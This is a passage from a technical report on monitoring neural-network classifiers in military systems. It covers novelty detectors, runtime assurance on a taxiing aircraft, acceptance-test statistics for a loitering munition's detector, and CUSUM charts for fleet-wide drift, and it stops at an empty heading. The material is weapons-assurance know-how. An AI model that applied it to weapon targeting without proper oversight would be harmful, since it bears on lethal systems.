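The order of preference reflects how quickly each source becomes inaccurate. If the measured velocity is off by 0.05 metres a second, the GPS monitor's position will be off by 3 metres after a minute, so it needs occasional corrections from the painted line. If the measured acceleration is off by 0.01 metres per second squared, the inertial monitor's position will be off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 4.5 metres after 30.

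A selector continually picks the monitor that assigns the highest confidence to its own estimate. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would stop if it braked now. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with a proof that the programs meet those specifications.

The slow command matters because the team wanted to avoid needless stops, which block the runway. For example, an aircraft travelling at 10 metres a second, braking at 2 metres per second squared and heading 5° away from the centreline needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways. At half the speed, it needs about 6 metres and drifts 0.5 metres. If it must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, it has to brake when it is 2.8 metres off at the higher speed, but can wait until it is 4.5 metres off at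 the lower speed. Slowing down therefore gives the network time to recover and the monitors time to produce a more certain result.

To create faults, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The morning network steered unsafely without monitors, but when monitors were used, the system slowed or halted the aircraft in both cases. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* concludes from example runs that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network, but gives no false alarm or miss rates. Cofer doesn't say whether these runs used the aircraft or the simulator, though choosing an exact time of day is much easier in a simulator.

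The novelty check played a small part in this success. The position monitors caught the bad steering, and the network-confidence monitor helped determine when the aircraft could return to normal. Using a novelty score this way is reasonable on a taxiway, because the camera still points along the route and the position monitors will catch a mistaken return. After a munition pulls out of its dive, its camera no longer points along its route, and it has no position monitors to catch a mistaken return to the dive.

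Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network itself. They can on a taxiway, where satellites, accelerometers and a painted line all give the aircraft's position. A drone's classifier for recognising vehicles has no comparable check, so the demonstration is good evidence for monitoring where a platform goes but much weaker evidence for monitoring what a model recognises.

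### Learning the conditions in which a network fails

The Berkeley team looked for the conditions in which Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet, failed. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) ran 500 simulated taxi runs, varying the time of day, clouds, rain, starting position and heading. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. The team then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, to predict when the aircraft would fail.

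The tree had to give a warning early enough for another controller to take over, so the researchers labelled each moment by what happened later. They skipped five time steps and called the moment safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the next ten. They also weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations, although it would raise more false alarms.

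The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It mostly raised alerts between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused TaxiNet to make errors. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The team added skid marks to the monitor's inputs. After ten time steps on a marked stretch, the new monitor handed control to a program that imitated a human driver, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet resumed control once the aircraft had passed the marks.

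All of this happened in simulation, and Torfah and colleagues show example runs rather than error rates. The monitor also got the skid marks' locations from the simulator. A real aircraft would need a runway survey or a second sensor to locate them, because the researchers advise against relying on the same camera whose images caused the network's errors.

This method's labels come from whether the aircraft stayed on course, so unlike a typical novelty detector, it needn't raise an alert for unusual weather that TaxiNet handles well. But the monitor can use only the conditions that someone chose to record, and skid marks weren't among them at first. Even a coarse division of the conditions gives 6,144 combinations, so 500 simulations can cover only a fraction of them.

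A developer who finds a weak spot can also try to remove it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues had earlier used the same toolkit to analyse the network and redesign the system, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020). According to Torfah and colleagues, retraining on images from clear afternoons fixed the problem with shadows. Developers can usually retrain for lighting because they can simulate it, but retraining is harder for vehicles they don't know the enemy has.

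### Vanderbilt's detectors

The Vanderbilt team built novelty detectors that score the camera image itself, so they don't need a list of conditions. In DARPA-funded work, Cai and Koutsoukos tested two of these detectors, the autoencoder and the network that maps familiar images close to a single point. The table gives their main results, with ranges covering different detector settings. A drive or clip counts as a miss if it contains OOD images and the detector never flags it.

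| Task and evidence | OOD inputs | False alarms | Misses | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, simulation | Heavier rain than in training | 0–2 of 108 drives | 0–2 of 92 drives | 0.6–1.2 s |
| Steering, simulation | Black lines painted on the road to mislead the car | Not reported | 0 of 105 drives | Not reported |
| Estimating changes of heading, recorded camera data | Sunny residential streets, after training on cloudy freeways | 0 of 50 clips | 0–1 of 50 clips | 1.4–2.3 s |

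These results are much better than those on near-OOD photographs or withheld radar vehicles, but the tasks were easier. Rain and sunshine change most of the image, and the recorded streets differed from the training data in both weather and surroundings. All the OOD clips came from one data set, so 50 clips are much less informative than 50 separate journeys. None of the tasks involved detecting an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

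In the braking test, the researchers searched for detector settings that gave few false alarms and a short delay, apparently on the same drives they used to report the results. If they had fixed the settings beforehand and the drives were independent, no misses in 92 drives would support a miss rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Tuning the settings on the test drives would make that figure too optimistic.

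They also ended each simulation at the first flag, so they didn't show that a fallback would have prevented a crash. A rough calculation suggests that it could have. In one drive, the rain exceeded its training limit after 2 seconds, the distance estimate became wrong by almost 9 metres, and the car hit the one ahead. If a flag had come 0.9 seconds after the rain exceeded the limit, and the car had been slowing as steadily as in a familiar drive, it would have been about 36 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 57 kilometres an hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 18 metres. The simulated rain changed only the picture, not the grip of the tyres. On a wet road, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 31 metres, leaving a margin of about 5 metres.

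The painted lines are the test closest to enemy action. They caused a crash in 69 of the 105 drives, and the detector flagged all 105, including the 36 without a crash. But the lines were designed to fool the steering, not the detector. Cai and Koutsoukos leave attacks on both the steering and the detector for future work, and an opponent who knew about the detector would have good reason to try them.

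### Several inputs instead of one

Cai and Koutsoukos found that combining evidence separated familiar from OOD images better than a single score did. The point-mapping detector combines evidence across a sliding window of recent frames. The autoencoder rebuilds one frame repeatedly, which adds no new view of the road, and its scores for familiar and OOD frames still overlapped by about 32%.

The autoencoder's detector then keeps a running total over successive frames. In one version, each frame adds its oddness minus 6, the total can't drop below 0, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds 156. If heavy rain gives every frame an oddness of 20, the total grows by 14 a frame and passes the limit on the twelfth. A single such frame adds only 14, and the next few ordinary frames bring the total back down. With this setting, the detector had no false alarms in 108 drives and no misses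 in 92. The 32% overlap was measured on frames rather than whole drives, so comparing it with these results doesn't directly show the size of the improvement.

A larger window can reveal a persistent change sooner because it contains more evidence. The point-mapping detector took an average of 17.8 frames to flag the rain with a window of 10 frames, and 13.3 with a window of 20 and a different threshold. Neither setting produced an error.

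The team also tried to make the detectors ignore irrelevant parts of the picture. In one familiar drive, a speed-limit sign raised the autoencoder's score because it couldn't rebuild the sign accurately. The researchers weighted each pixel by its influence on the distance estimate. This reduced the sign's effect, but the number of false alarms across the twelve settings in the main braking comparison stayed at eight. The weighted detectors also took slightly longer to flag rain, which Cai and Koutsoukos consider reasonable because light extra rain hardly affected the distance estimate.

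Vanderbilt University lists several related monitors. One identifies which feature of an image probably made it unfamiliar, to help the system choose a response. Its developers tested it in a driving simulator and on recorded road images. Another requests a new sensor input when a classification is uncertain, which reduced errors on a set of traffic-sign images.

There is less evidence from military hardware. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, includes the undersea vehicle among the monitors' test cases and marks moments when the vehicle lost sight of a pipe, but gives no false alarm or miss rates for it. DARPA's account of the seabed mission reports savings in time and energy instead of these rates.

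### What passed into later work

The clearest products of the programme are software tools. Berkeley's VerifAI is open source. Vanderbilt's toolchain lets developers design a system, train its networks, build a monitor for each and generate part of the code that connects them. DARPA set up a public portal for tools from the programme. A programme office can therefore try some of these methods without writing all the software itself, but it still has to supply its own sensor data and tests.

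The Collins team later tested a neural network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a setup with a test aircraft, an intruder aircraft and a conventional backup planner. Software predicts where both aircraft will go under each plan and selects a plan that keeps them far enough apart. The team tried different encounters, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Cofer gives no success rates and doesn't say which of these tests took place in flight. A separate mathematical check found that the network sometimes failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A limited number of flights could easily have missed this fault.

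The programme's influence on standards is harder to establish. The taxiing system followed ASTM's existing F3269 standard, so the demonstration does not show that the programme shaped it. By 2023, Cofer was presenting the certification process that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were developing for machine learning in aviation. Collins had worked with the European aviation regulator on mathematical checks for neural networks, using a model that predicts the remaining life of equipment. Cofer's list of methods for trustworthy machine learning includes runtime assurance and OOD monitoring. The same people and ideas were therefore present in civil standards work, but none of this shows that a military programme adopted a detector.

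DARPA carried some of the ideas into a new research programme. In June 2022 it published a call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema* credits Neema with conceiving both programmes. According to CSIAC, a defence information centre, the new programme combines neural networks with explicit rules and reasoning. The Collins project within it includes run-time monitoring and continually evaluated assurance cases. One intended use is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

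Vanderbilt also had contact with Air Force researchers. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, has a co-author from the Air Force Research Laboratory. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) described the programme in *Assured Autonomy*, but did not report that any weapon or vehicle had adopted its tools.

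These sources don't name a fielded military platform that carries one of the detectors, though a programme could have used them without announcing it. In 2023, Cofer thought that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be ready for critical aviation uses, but that vision networks would remain difficult wherever a system needs the highest levels of assurance.

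## Testing the check before fielding and after each model update

An acceptance test measures how often a detector misses unfamiliar inputs, how often it flags familiar ones, and whether the platform responds to its flags in time. The test covers only the kinds of unfamiliar inputs that testers thought to include. Its results apply only to the version of the model tested, so an update can invalidate them.

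### An acceptance test in six steps

Suppose the programme office has tightened the loitering munition's limit on misses from 5% to 1%. A test could then run in this order:

1. The programme office writes its limits as numbers, here a miss rate below 1% on unlisted vehicles and a false alarm rate below 10% on T-72s.
2. An independent test team films T-72s in the listed conditions. It uses none of the footage that trained the model or set the threshold.
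3. The team films unlisted vehicles and divides them by kind. The developers might get buses and tractors to work with, while the team keeps fire engines, excavators and unlisted tanks to itself.
4. The developers freeze the model, the detector and the threshold, and the team fixes the pass mark.
5. The team measures the detector alone, on the munition's own processor.
6. The team measures the whole system, including the operator and the break-off manoeuvre.

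Hodge and colleagues recommend numerical limits because "a robust OOD detector" is too vague a target for developers, and they call for independent testers to verify the model before deployment. The UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), requires separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification. Where possible, teams should also collect the verification data separately. Randomly dividing one day's footage would not achieve this, because images of the same bus could appear in both sets.

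Keeping some kinds of vehicle hidden from the developers matters because, as Hodge and colleagues note, a model can do well on the OOD data its developers knew about and poorly on other OOD data. Each kind stays hidden for only one test. If the detector misses fire engines and the developers retrain on them, the team needs another hidden kind. Some detectors are built on large pretrained models, whose original training data may have included fire engines. That exposure is an advantage in service, but it makes a good result on fire engines weak evidence of how the detector would handle a tank that has never appeared on the internet.

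The threshold has to be final before anyone scores the hidden vehicles. Otherwise the team could set it just below the lowest-scoring fire engine and report no misses.

The test also needs a pass mark for false alarms. In 200 independent encounters with T-72s, the detector can flag at most 12 if the team wants 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 10%. A programme may have only a few real T-72s, and repeated passes over the same tank are not fully independent, even on different days.

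### How many trials a claim needs

For the original 5% limit, 59 unlisted vehicles without a miss were enough for 95% confidence. A 1% limit takes 299 independent trials without a miss, because 0.99^*n* first drops below 5% at *n* = 299.

A detector has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. The table shows three versions of the test, all supporting the same claim.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
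|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The team has to choose a version of the test before starting it. If it plans 299 trials but is willing to extend the test to 473 after one miss, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A team can easily reach 299 trials with video but learn little from them. Ten buses filmed for 30 frames each give 300 frames, but the detector will score neighbouring frames of the same bus almost identically. If the results for any two frames of a bus have a correlation of ρ, and each bus appears in *m* frames, the number of independent trials is roughly the number of frames divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 11 independent trials, which, without a miss, support only the claim that the miss rate is below 24%. If the detector misses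 nothing, the team can't estimate ρ from the results, so it is safer to count each vehicle once.

Trials on separate vehicles may still not be independent. Suppose the 299 vehicles belong to 40 kinds, and the detector tends to catch either every vehicle of a kind or none. The test then has closer to 40 independent trials than 299, and a perfect result supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 7%. If the test instead uses 299 different fire engines, it gives strong evidence about fire engines but almost none about excavators. If dirty lenses, snow and unlisted vehicles each have a 1% limit on misses, each needs its own 299 trials.

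### Novelties nobody thought of

Suppose a tenth of the unfamiliar vehicles a detector encounters in service are of kinds that nobody thought to test, and it misses 60% of those. Even if it misses only 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate is about 7%. The test results wouldn't show this, and adding more vehicles of the kinds already tested wouldn't help.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the difficulties with black-box components. The Ministry of Defence considers it unlikely that anyone can identify every input outside a system's intended design, so it requires developers to define and demonstrate a response to those they can reasonably expect. It then matters who decides which inputs to include. A fire engine should be included, but reviewers could reasonably disagree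 about a burnt-out bus under a camouflage net.

The easiest partial solution is to withhold known classes from training. The result can depend heavily on which classes the team withholds, as it did when Lee and Kim swapped the known and unknown vehicles in their radar test. Testers should therefore try several splits and report the worst result as well as the average. Each split requires a new classifier trained without the withheld vehicles, so the team is testing models similar to the one it will field. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the method than about the finished product.

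Simulation lets testers combine snow, dusk and a damaged lens, which they could rarely arrange outdoors. But the Ministry of Defence warns that AI can rely on different features from those a person would notice, so an image that looks realistic to people may still be a poor test. Testers can check for this by simulating familiar conditions too. If the detector flags 5% of real T-72s on a clear day and 40% of simulated ones, it is reacting to the simulation, and its high detection rate on simulated snow is little evidence that it would detect real snow.

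Developers can also generate images of unfamiliar objects. Hodge and colleagues describe Dream-Box, a method that generates these objects directly as images, so people can look at the ones a detector misses. They caution that generators learn from existing data and can repeat its gaps.

Testers who vary conditions on a regular grid can miss failures between the grid points. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that standard experimental designs assume smooth behaviour between tested conditions, but a learned model's output can change sharply after a small change in its input. It suggests searching for failures, using each result to choose the next test. If the detector barely catches a fire engine at dusk, the next trial might add light fog. A search like this can find a weakness that 299 random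 trials would miss, but the share of its trials that fail is not an estimate of the miss rate in service. The team needs both random trials and a search, and should report the results separately.

Field trials in new places are the best of these answers, because the testers choose the place but not what the detector sees there. But they are slow. A drone that follows 200 vehicles an hour, 1% of them unlisted, needs about 150 hours to see 299 unlisted vehicles. Someone also has to identify every vehicle by other means, including those the detector didn't flag, to find the ones it missed.

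These trials can at least indicate how likely the drone is to meet kinds of object that the trials missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If the drone meets 400 unlisted vehicles and 20 are of kinds seen only once, the chance that the next unlisted vehicle will be of a new kind is about 20/400, or 5%. The estimate holds only for places similar to the trial sites, and it fails against an enemy who builds something new to fool the sensor.

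### Testing the response to a flag

A runtime assurance system needs more tests than the model alone, because the monitor, the switch and the fallback can each fail. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists six things to verify. For the munition, they become these questions:

- Does the detector recognise in real time when the classifier is unreliable?
- Does the munition switch to breaking off, and back again, promptly and reliably?
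- Does the break-off manoeuvre work in the situations that trigger it?
- Do the parts cause trouble together, for example when pulling up changes the view, clears the flag and restarts the attack?
- Can a tired or distracted operator still answer in time?
- Does everything still work within the available power and cooling?

Flying 299 live dives at unlisted vehicles would be expensive. The team could instead test the detector on recordings of vehicles and test the response with artificial flags, some of them in a simulator. To support the same 1% limit, it could show with 97.5% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.5% of vehicles, and separately that the response fails after fewer than 0.5% of flags. Each claim needs 736 trials without a failure. Splitting the test takes more trials, though cheaper ones. Some complete flights remain necessary because separate tests can miss faults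 that affect both parts, such as an overheated processor that slows the detector and the guidance software together.

The team can also test the monitor by breaking the classifier on purpose. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) suggests simulating a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes a model fail when a chosen pattern appears, and checking that the monitor detects the failure. A novelty detector might miss the failure if the pattern is a small sticker on an otherwise ordinary tank. In that case, the team may need a different monitor to catch such failures.

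These are developmental tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets separate procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### After an update

Retraining can improve a classifier but break its out-of-distribution detector. Suppose the old network placed T-72s around the point (4, 1) in a space of two features, and the detector stores that point as the T-72 mean and flags any input more than 2 units from it. The retrained network places T-72s around (1, 4) and a fire engine at (3, 1). If nobody updates the stored mean, the detector flags a T-72 at (1, 4), which is 4.2 units away, and accepts the fire engine, which is 1 unit away. With the mean updated to (1, 4), the fire engine is 3.6 units away and the detector flags it.

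A refitted detector may perform worse than the previous one. Hodge and colleagues cite evidence that adapting a large pretrained model to a particular task can make its OOD detection less robust. They also cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced performance. Hurriedly labeling new images and retraining on them carries both risks, even if accuracy on T-72s rises.

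The table lists what to refit and retest after common changes.

| Change | Refit | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Stored features, class means, covariance and threshold | Everything, with some new hidden kinds |
| New vehicle type on the label list | The same, after moving that type from the OOD data to the familiar data | Everything, especially unlisted vehicles that resemble the new type |
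| Compressed model or new processor | Stored features and threshold, using the compressed model on the new processor | Both error rates, slowest running time, heat and power |
| New camera or image processing | Threshold, and the classifier if its accuracy has dropped | Everything |
| New theatre | Threshold, using local images of familiar vehicles | Both error rates on local vehicles |
| New threshold alone | Nothing | Both error rates and the operator's workload |
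| New operator screen or fallback | Time limits | The response to a flag |

The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, partly to catch any ability the model has lost. The overall miss rate can hide such a loss. If the old and new versions each miss 10 of 500 unlisted vehicles, both have a miss rate of 2%, but the new version may miss every fire engine in the set while the old one missed none. Testers should run both versions on the same images and examine each vehicle that only the new one misses.

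Full retesting conflicts with the American Directive 3000.09's demand for rapid reprogramming. A sensible compromise is to run automated tests on stored images after every update, then fly a smaller set of trials before release. Developers should also release the model, detector and threshold as a single package, so that if a new version fails in service, crews can restore the whole previous package instead of pairing an old detector with a new model. Stored tests become less reliable with reuse. After ten updates chosen partly for their scores on the same images of fire engines, those images no longer work as a held-out test.

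### Evidence for the safety case

A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe. It could defensibly state that the detector caught all 299 unlisted vehicles in daylight at two named sites, and that these vehicles belonged to 40 kinds, none of which the developers had seen. It would also give the confidence limit twice, once counting vehicles and once counting kinds. None of these tests can support the broader claim that the detector catches 99% of unfamiliar objects.

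The case should also include the false alarm results, the slowest running time on the actual processor, the whole-system trial results and a list of changes that would require a retest. Running times need particular attention because, according to Hodge and colleagues, very few research papers report them and even fewer consider the worst case. They also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a 1% failure rate can still cause serious accidents.

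The case should also include known failures. Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, advises in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* that people who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a file that contains 299 successes but no failed searches, rejected versions or troublesome vehicles.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which applies to British military systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, says that testing AI in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible. It asks that safety cases include the uncertainty in their risk figures, and that monitoring continue in service to look for evidence against the safety claim. It also recommends that early applications keep the model fixed after training and use conventionally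 developed safety monitors to limit what the system can do. A learned novelty detector is not conventionally developed, so a drone that relied on one would still need simple checks on height, speed and location.

If the evidence is too weak, the programme can narrow the claim, for example by restricting the munition to areas without civilian traffic. If the difficulty of assuring an AI system still leaves too much risk, the Ministry of Defence's directive forbids using AI for the task.

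## Adding up flags across a fleet

Suppose an aircraft's detector normally flags 1% of tracks as out-of-distribution, and a change in conditions raises the rate to 1.2%. With 2,000 independent tracks a week, the expected count rises from 20 flags to 24. The standard deviation of the weekly count is √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.4, so four extra flags can't be distinguished from chance variation. Across forty such aircraft, the expected count rises from 800 to 960, with a standard deviation of 28. That rise is 5.7 standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance. An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal would detect the change in the first week about 99% of the time for the fleet, but only about 3% of the time for one aircraft.

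### When the tracks are not independent

The tracks one aircraft follows in a week share a lens, a theatre and often the weather, so their flags are correlated. The correction used earlier for video frames applies here too. With *m* = 2,000 tracks per aircraft and a correlation of only ρ = 0.012, the divisor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ is 25. The fleet's 80,000 tracks are equivalent to 3,200 independent ones, and the signal shrinks by a factor of √25 = 5, from 5.7 standard deviations to 1.1.

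Even a correlation of 0.012 means that each aircraft's underlying weekly flag rate varies around 1% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. An aircraft might have a rate of 0.2% one week and 2.5% another. If the whole fleet flies in the same weather, flags are also correlated between aircraft, so adding aircraft helps even less.

Analysts should therefore measure how much the fleet's weekly total has varied in the past instead of calculating it from the number of tracks. In this example the real standard deviation is 141 flags, but the calculation gives 28. If analysts used 28, their three-standard-deviation limit would be 84 flags above normal, and more than a quarter of ordinary weeks would exceed it.

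### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence over time. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, use it to monitor hospitals for a rise in bad outcomes. For a fleet, the running total after track *t* is

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + W_t)

where W_t is log(c_A/c_0) if the detector flags the track and log((1 − c_A)/(1 − c_0)) if it doesn't. Here c_0 is the normal flag rate and c_A is the smallest rate that would be unacceptable. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, *h*.

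With a normal flag rate of 1% and a higher rate of 1.2%, each flag adds 0.182 to the total and each unflagged track subtracts 0.002. The total tends to fall when the flag rate is 1% and climb when it is 1.2%. Because the total can't drop below zero, a long period with few flags doesn't delay a later alarm, as it can with a standard conformal martingale.

The choice of *h* is a trade-off between false alarms and delay. These are rough averages for the forty aircraft if their tracks are independent:

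| Limit *h* | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 weeks | 2 days |
| 8 | 4 years | 3 days |
| 10 | 30 years | 4 days |

A single aircraft with a limit of 8 would need about 19 weeks to detect the same rise. Hubig and colleagues found a similar problem for small hospitals, where most simulated charts raised no alarm within the observation period even though performance had worsened.

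When tracks are correlated, analysts can chart a running sum based on weekly totals instead. Each week, they add the number of real standard deviations by which the total exceeds its normal level, minus an allowance *k*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift the chart is meant to detect. According to the software company SigmaXL, a chart with *k* = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of *h* = 5 gives a false alarm about every 465 points and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10. With one point per week, the correlated fleet would have a false alarm about every nine years but take roughly two months to detect the rise.

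CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay when the distributions before and after the change are known and the one before it stays constant, according to *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper that applies the test to self-driving cars. A fleet won't meet these conditions exactly, so its analysts have to check the false alarm rate on real data. Hubig and colleagues simulate many normal runs, record the highest total in each, and set a limit that only, say, 5% of those totals exceed. For a fleet, the simulation should draw whole aircraft-weeks from past records to preserve the correlation between tracks.

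*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows that calibration can fail badly. In a simulation based on scores from a text classifier, CUSUM detected a change affecting 12% of inputs after 88 steps and one affecting 4% after 931. But with more varied normal text, its false alarm rate approached 100% in one run and was below 7% in another run of nominally the same experiment. The researchers did not resolve the discrepancy and do not claim that CUSUM is robust.

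### Experiments on detecting a shift

Analysts can also compare a whole batch of model outputs or features with a reference batch. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) made this comparison using only the classifier's predicted labels. If a drone fleet's classifier usually labels 10% of vehicles as T-72s and the share jumps to 30%, either the traffic or the classifier's behaviour has changed.

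*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. The best test overall examined the classifier's softmax percentages one class at a time and corrected for the number of classes. The table shows how often this test detected various changes, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
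|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Some or all images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Any tested change, affecting 10% of images | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a small share of inputs has changed. Counting a detector's flags is a form of outlier detection, because the count depends only on the extreme scores.

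They also found shifts that did no harm. In one experiment, the training photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the new photographs showed them from the opposite side. The test detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate.

The experiment closest to a flag-rate chart comes from medicine. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues fed novelty scores into a CUSUM chart. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of OOD images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, and the chart detected the change within two days. But the OOD images were other kinds of medical scan, which the detector separated from chest X-rays with 99.5% accuracy, so a fleet looking for a new type of tank would have a much weaker signal.

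Almansour and Tonguz's window tests on aerial photographs showed that pooling can compensate for a weak detector. Their timings did not include the time needed to fill a window. At 2,000 tracks a week per aircraft, one aircraft would need more than five hours to fill a window of 64, while forty would need about eight minutes. The results also varied with the network and the new data, so a fleet's analysts should try several tests on their own records.

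### Finding the cause across many devices

Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) built Nazar, a system that combines flags from many phones. Each phone flags an image if its classifier's confidence is below 90%, then sends the flag to a central log with the time, place and device identity. The system adds the weather from a public source. Phones also upload about 1% of their images.

Software then searches the log for conditions that are common among flagged images. In the researchers' example, the log has five entries from New York and Helsinki. Both entries from snowy weather have flags, and so does one of the three from clear weather, so a flag is three times as likely in snow. New York also looks like a possible cause, because two of its three entries have flags. But once the software removes the flags on the snowy entries, New York has only one flag in three entries and no longer qualifies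 as a cause.

The individual flags were unreliable. When half the images were altered, the detector's best F1 score was 0.73. F1 combines the share of flags that are genuine with the share of altered images the detector catches, and 1 is perfect. The search for causes was much more accurate. In eight tests with different combinations of rain, snow and fog, it grouped the images perfectly in seven and scored 0.87 out of 1 in the other.

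These tests were easier than real operations because the log always contained the true cause. The researchers added artificial weather effects to every photograph from a day with the relevant weather, and the log recorded the weather. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that if a bad batch of lenses caused the flags and the log didn't list the lens maker, the system might wrongly attribute the flags to a location or a phone model. A military log should therefore include the place, the weather, the lens and sensor serial numbers, the last cleaning, the software version and the threshold.

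### What to send over a limited link

The table compares what one aircraft could send each week over a link of 10 kilobits a second, assuming 2,000 tracks, 512 features per track, four bytes per number and 100 kilobytes per image.

| Message | Size | Sending time | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags and tracks | A few bytes | Under a second | Monitoring the overall flag rate |
| Average of each feature | 2 KB | 2 seconds | Detecting some shifts that leave the scores unchanged |
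| Every novelty score | 8 KB | 6 seconds | Comparing whole distributions and trying other thresholds |
| Flag and conditions for every track, at 50 bytes each | 100 KB | 80 seconds | Finding the cause |
| Every feature of every track | 4 MB | 55 minutes | Running more detailed tests |
| The 20 flagged images and 20 random ones | 4 MB | 53 minutes | Checking the model's answers |
| Every image | 200 MB | 44 hours | Retraining and full investigation |

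Analysts can learn much more from scores than from flags. If the scores follow a bell curve, a general shift of just 0.07 standard deviations is enough to raise the flag rate from 1% to 1.2%. With 2,000 independent tracks, that shift would move the average score by 3.1 times its standard deviation, compared with 0.9 for the number of flags. One aircraft could nearly detect the change by itself. But if the rise came from four new vehicles that each scored four standard deviations above average, the average would move by only 0.4 times its standard deviation, and the number of flags would be the better signal. If aircraft send their scores, analysts can check both the average and the number of flags.

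Another option is to do part of the analysis on the aircraft. In *Shift Happens* (2025), devices that train a shared model calculate how far their own data have shifted and send the result to a central server with summaries of their features and labels. The server compares the results with thresholds set on unshifted data.

A sensible plan is to send the scores and conditions during the flight and collect the images after landing. Sending the scores and conditions takes under 90 seconds in total. If radio silence or jamming prevents that, the aircraft can send only the number of scores in each of 20 ranges, which takes 40 bytes. The random images matter because flagged images alone can't show what the detector is missing.

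### Why a higher rate may mean something else

Very different events can raise the fleet's rate from 1% to 1.2%:

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| General drift | Every aircraft's rate rises to 1.2% | The rise appears across the fleet |
| New mission | 5% of tracks move from desert, where the rate is 1%, to towns, where it is 5% | Neither theatre's own rate has changed |
| Dirty lens | One aircraft flags 9% of its tracks | The other 39 have normal rates |
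| Different threshold | Ten aircraft use a setting that flags 1.8% | The rise disappears when analysts apply one threshold to all the scores |
| New vehicle | A new type makes up about 0.2% of tracks, and the detector flags 90% of them | The flagged images look alike |

Separate charts for each aircraft and theatre help distinguish these causes, but they add false alarms. If each of the forty aircraft had an alarm set at 34 flags a week, chance alone would trigger an alarm somewhere in the fleet about every ten weeks, even if the tracks were independent.

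*Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a method hospital statisticians have for handling a changing mix of cases, which weighs each patient's outcome against that patient's expected risk. A fleet could do the same with the expected flag rate for each place and season. In a chart set to detect a 20% increase in the odds of a flag, an unflagged track over desert would subtract 0.002 from the running total, while one over a town would subtract 0.010 because a flag was more likely there. If the expected rates were right, moving aircraft from desert to town would not by itself raise an alarm.

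### What the rate leaves out

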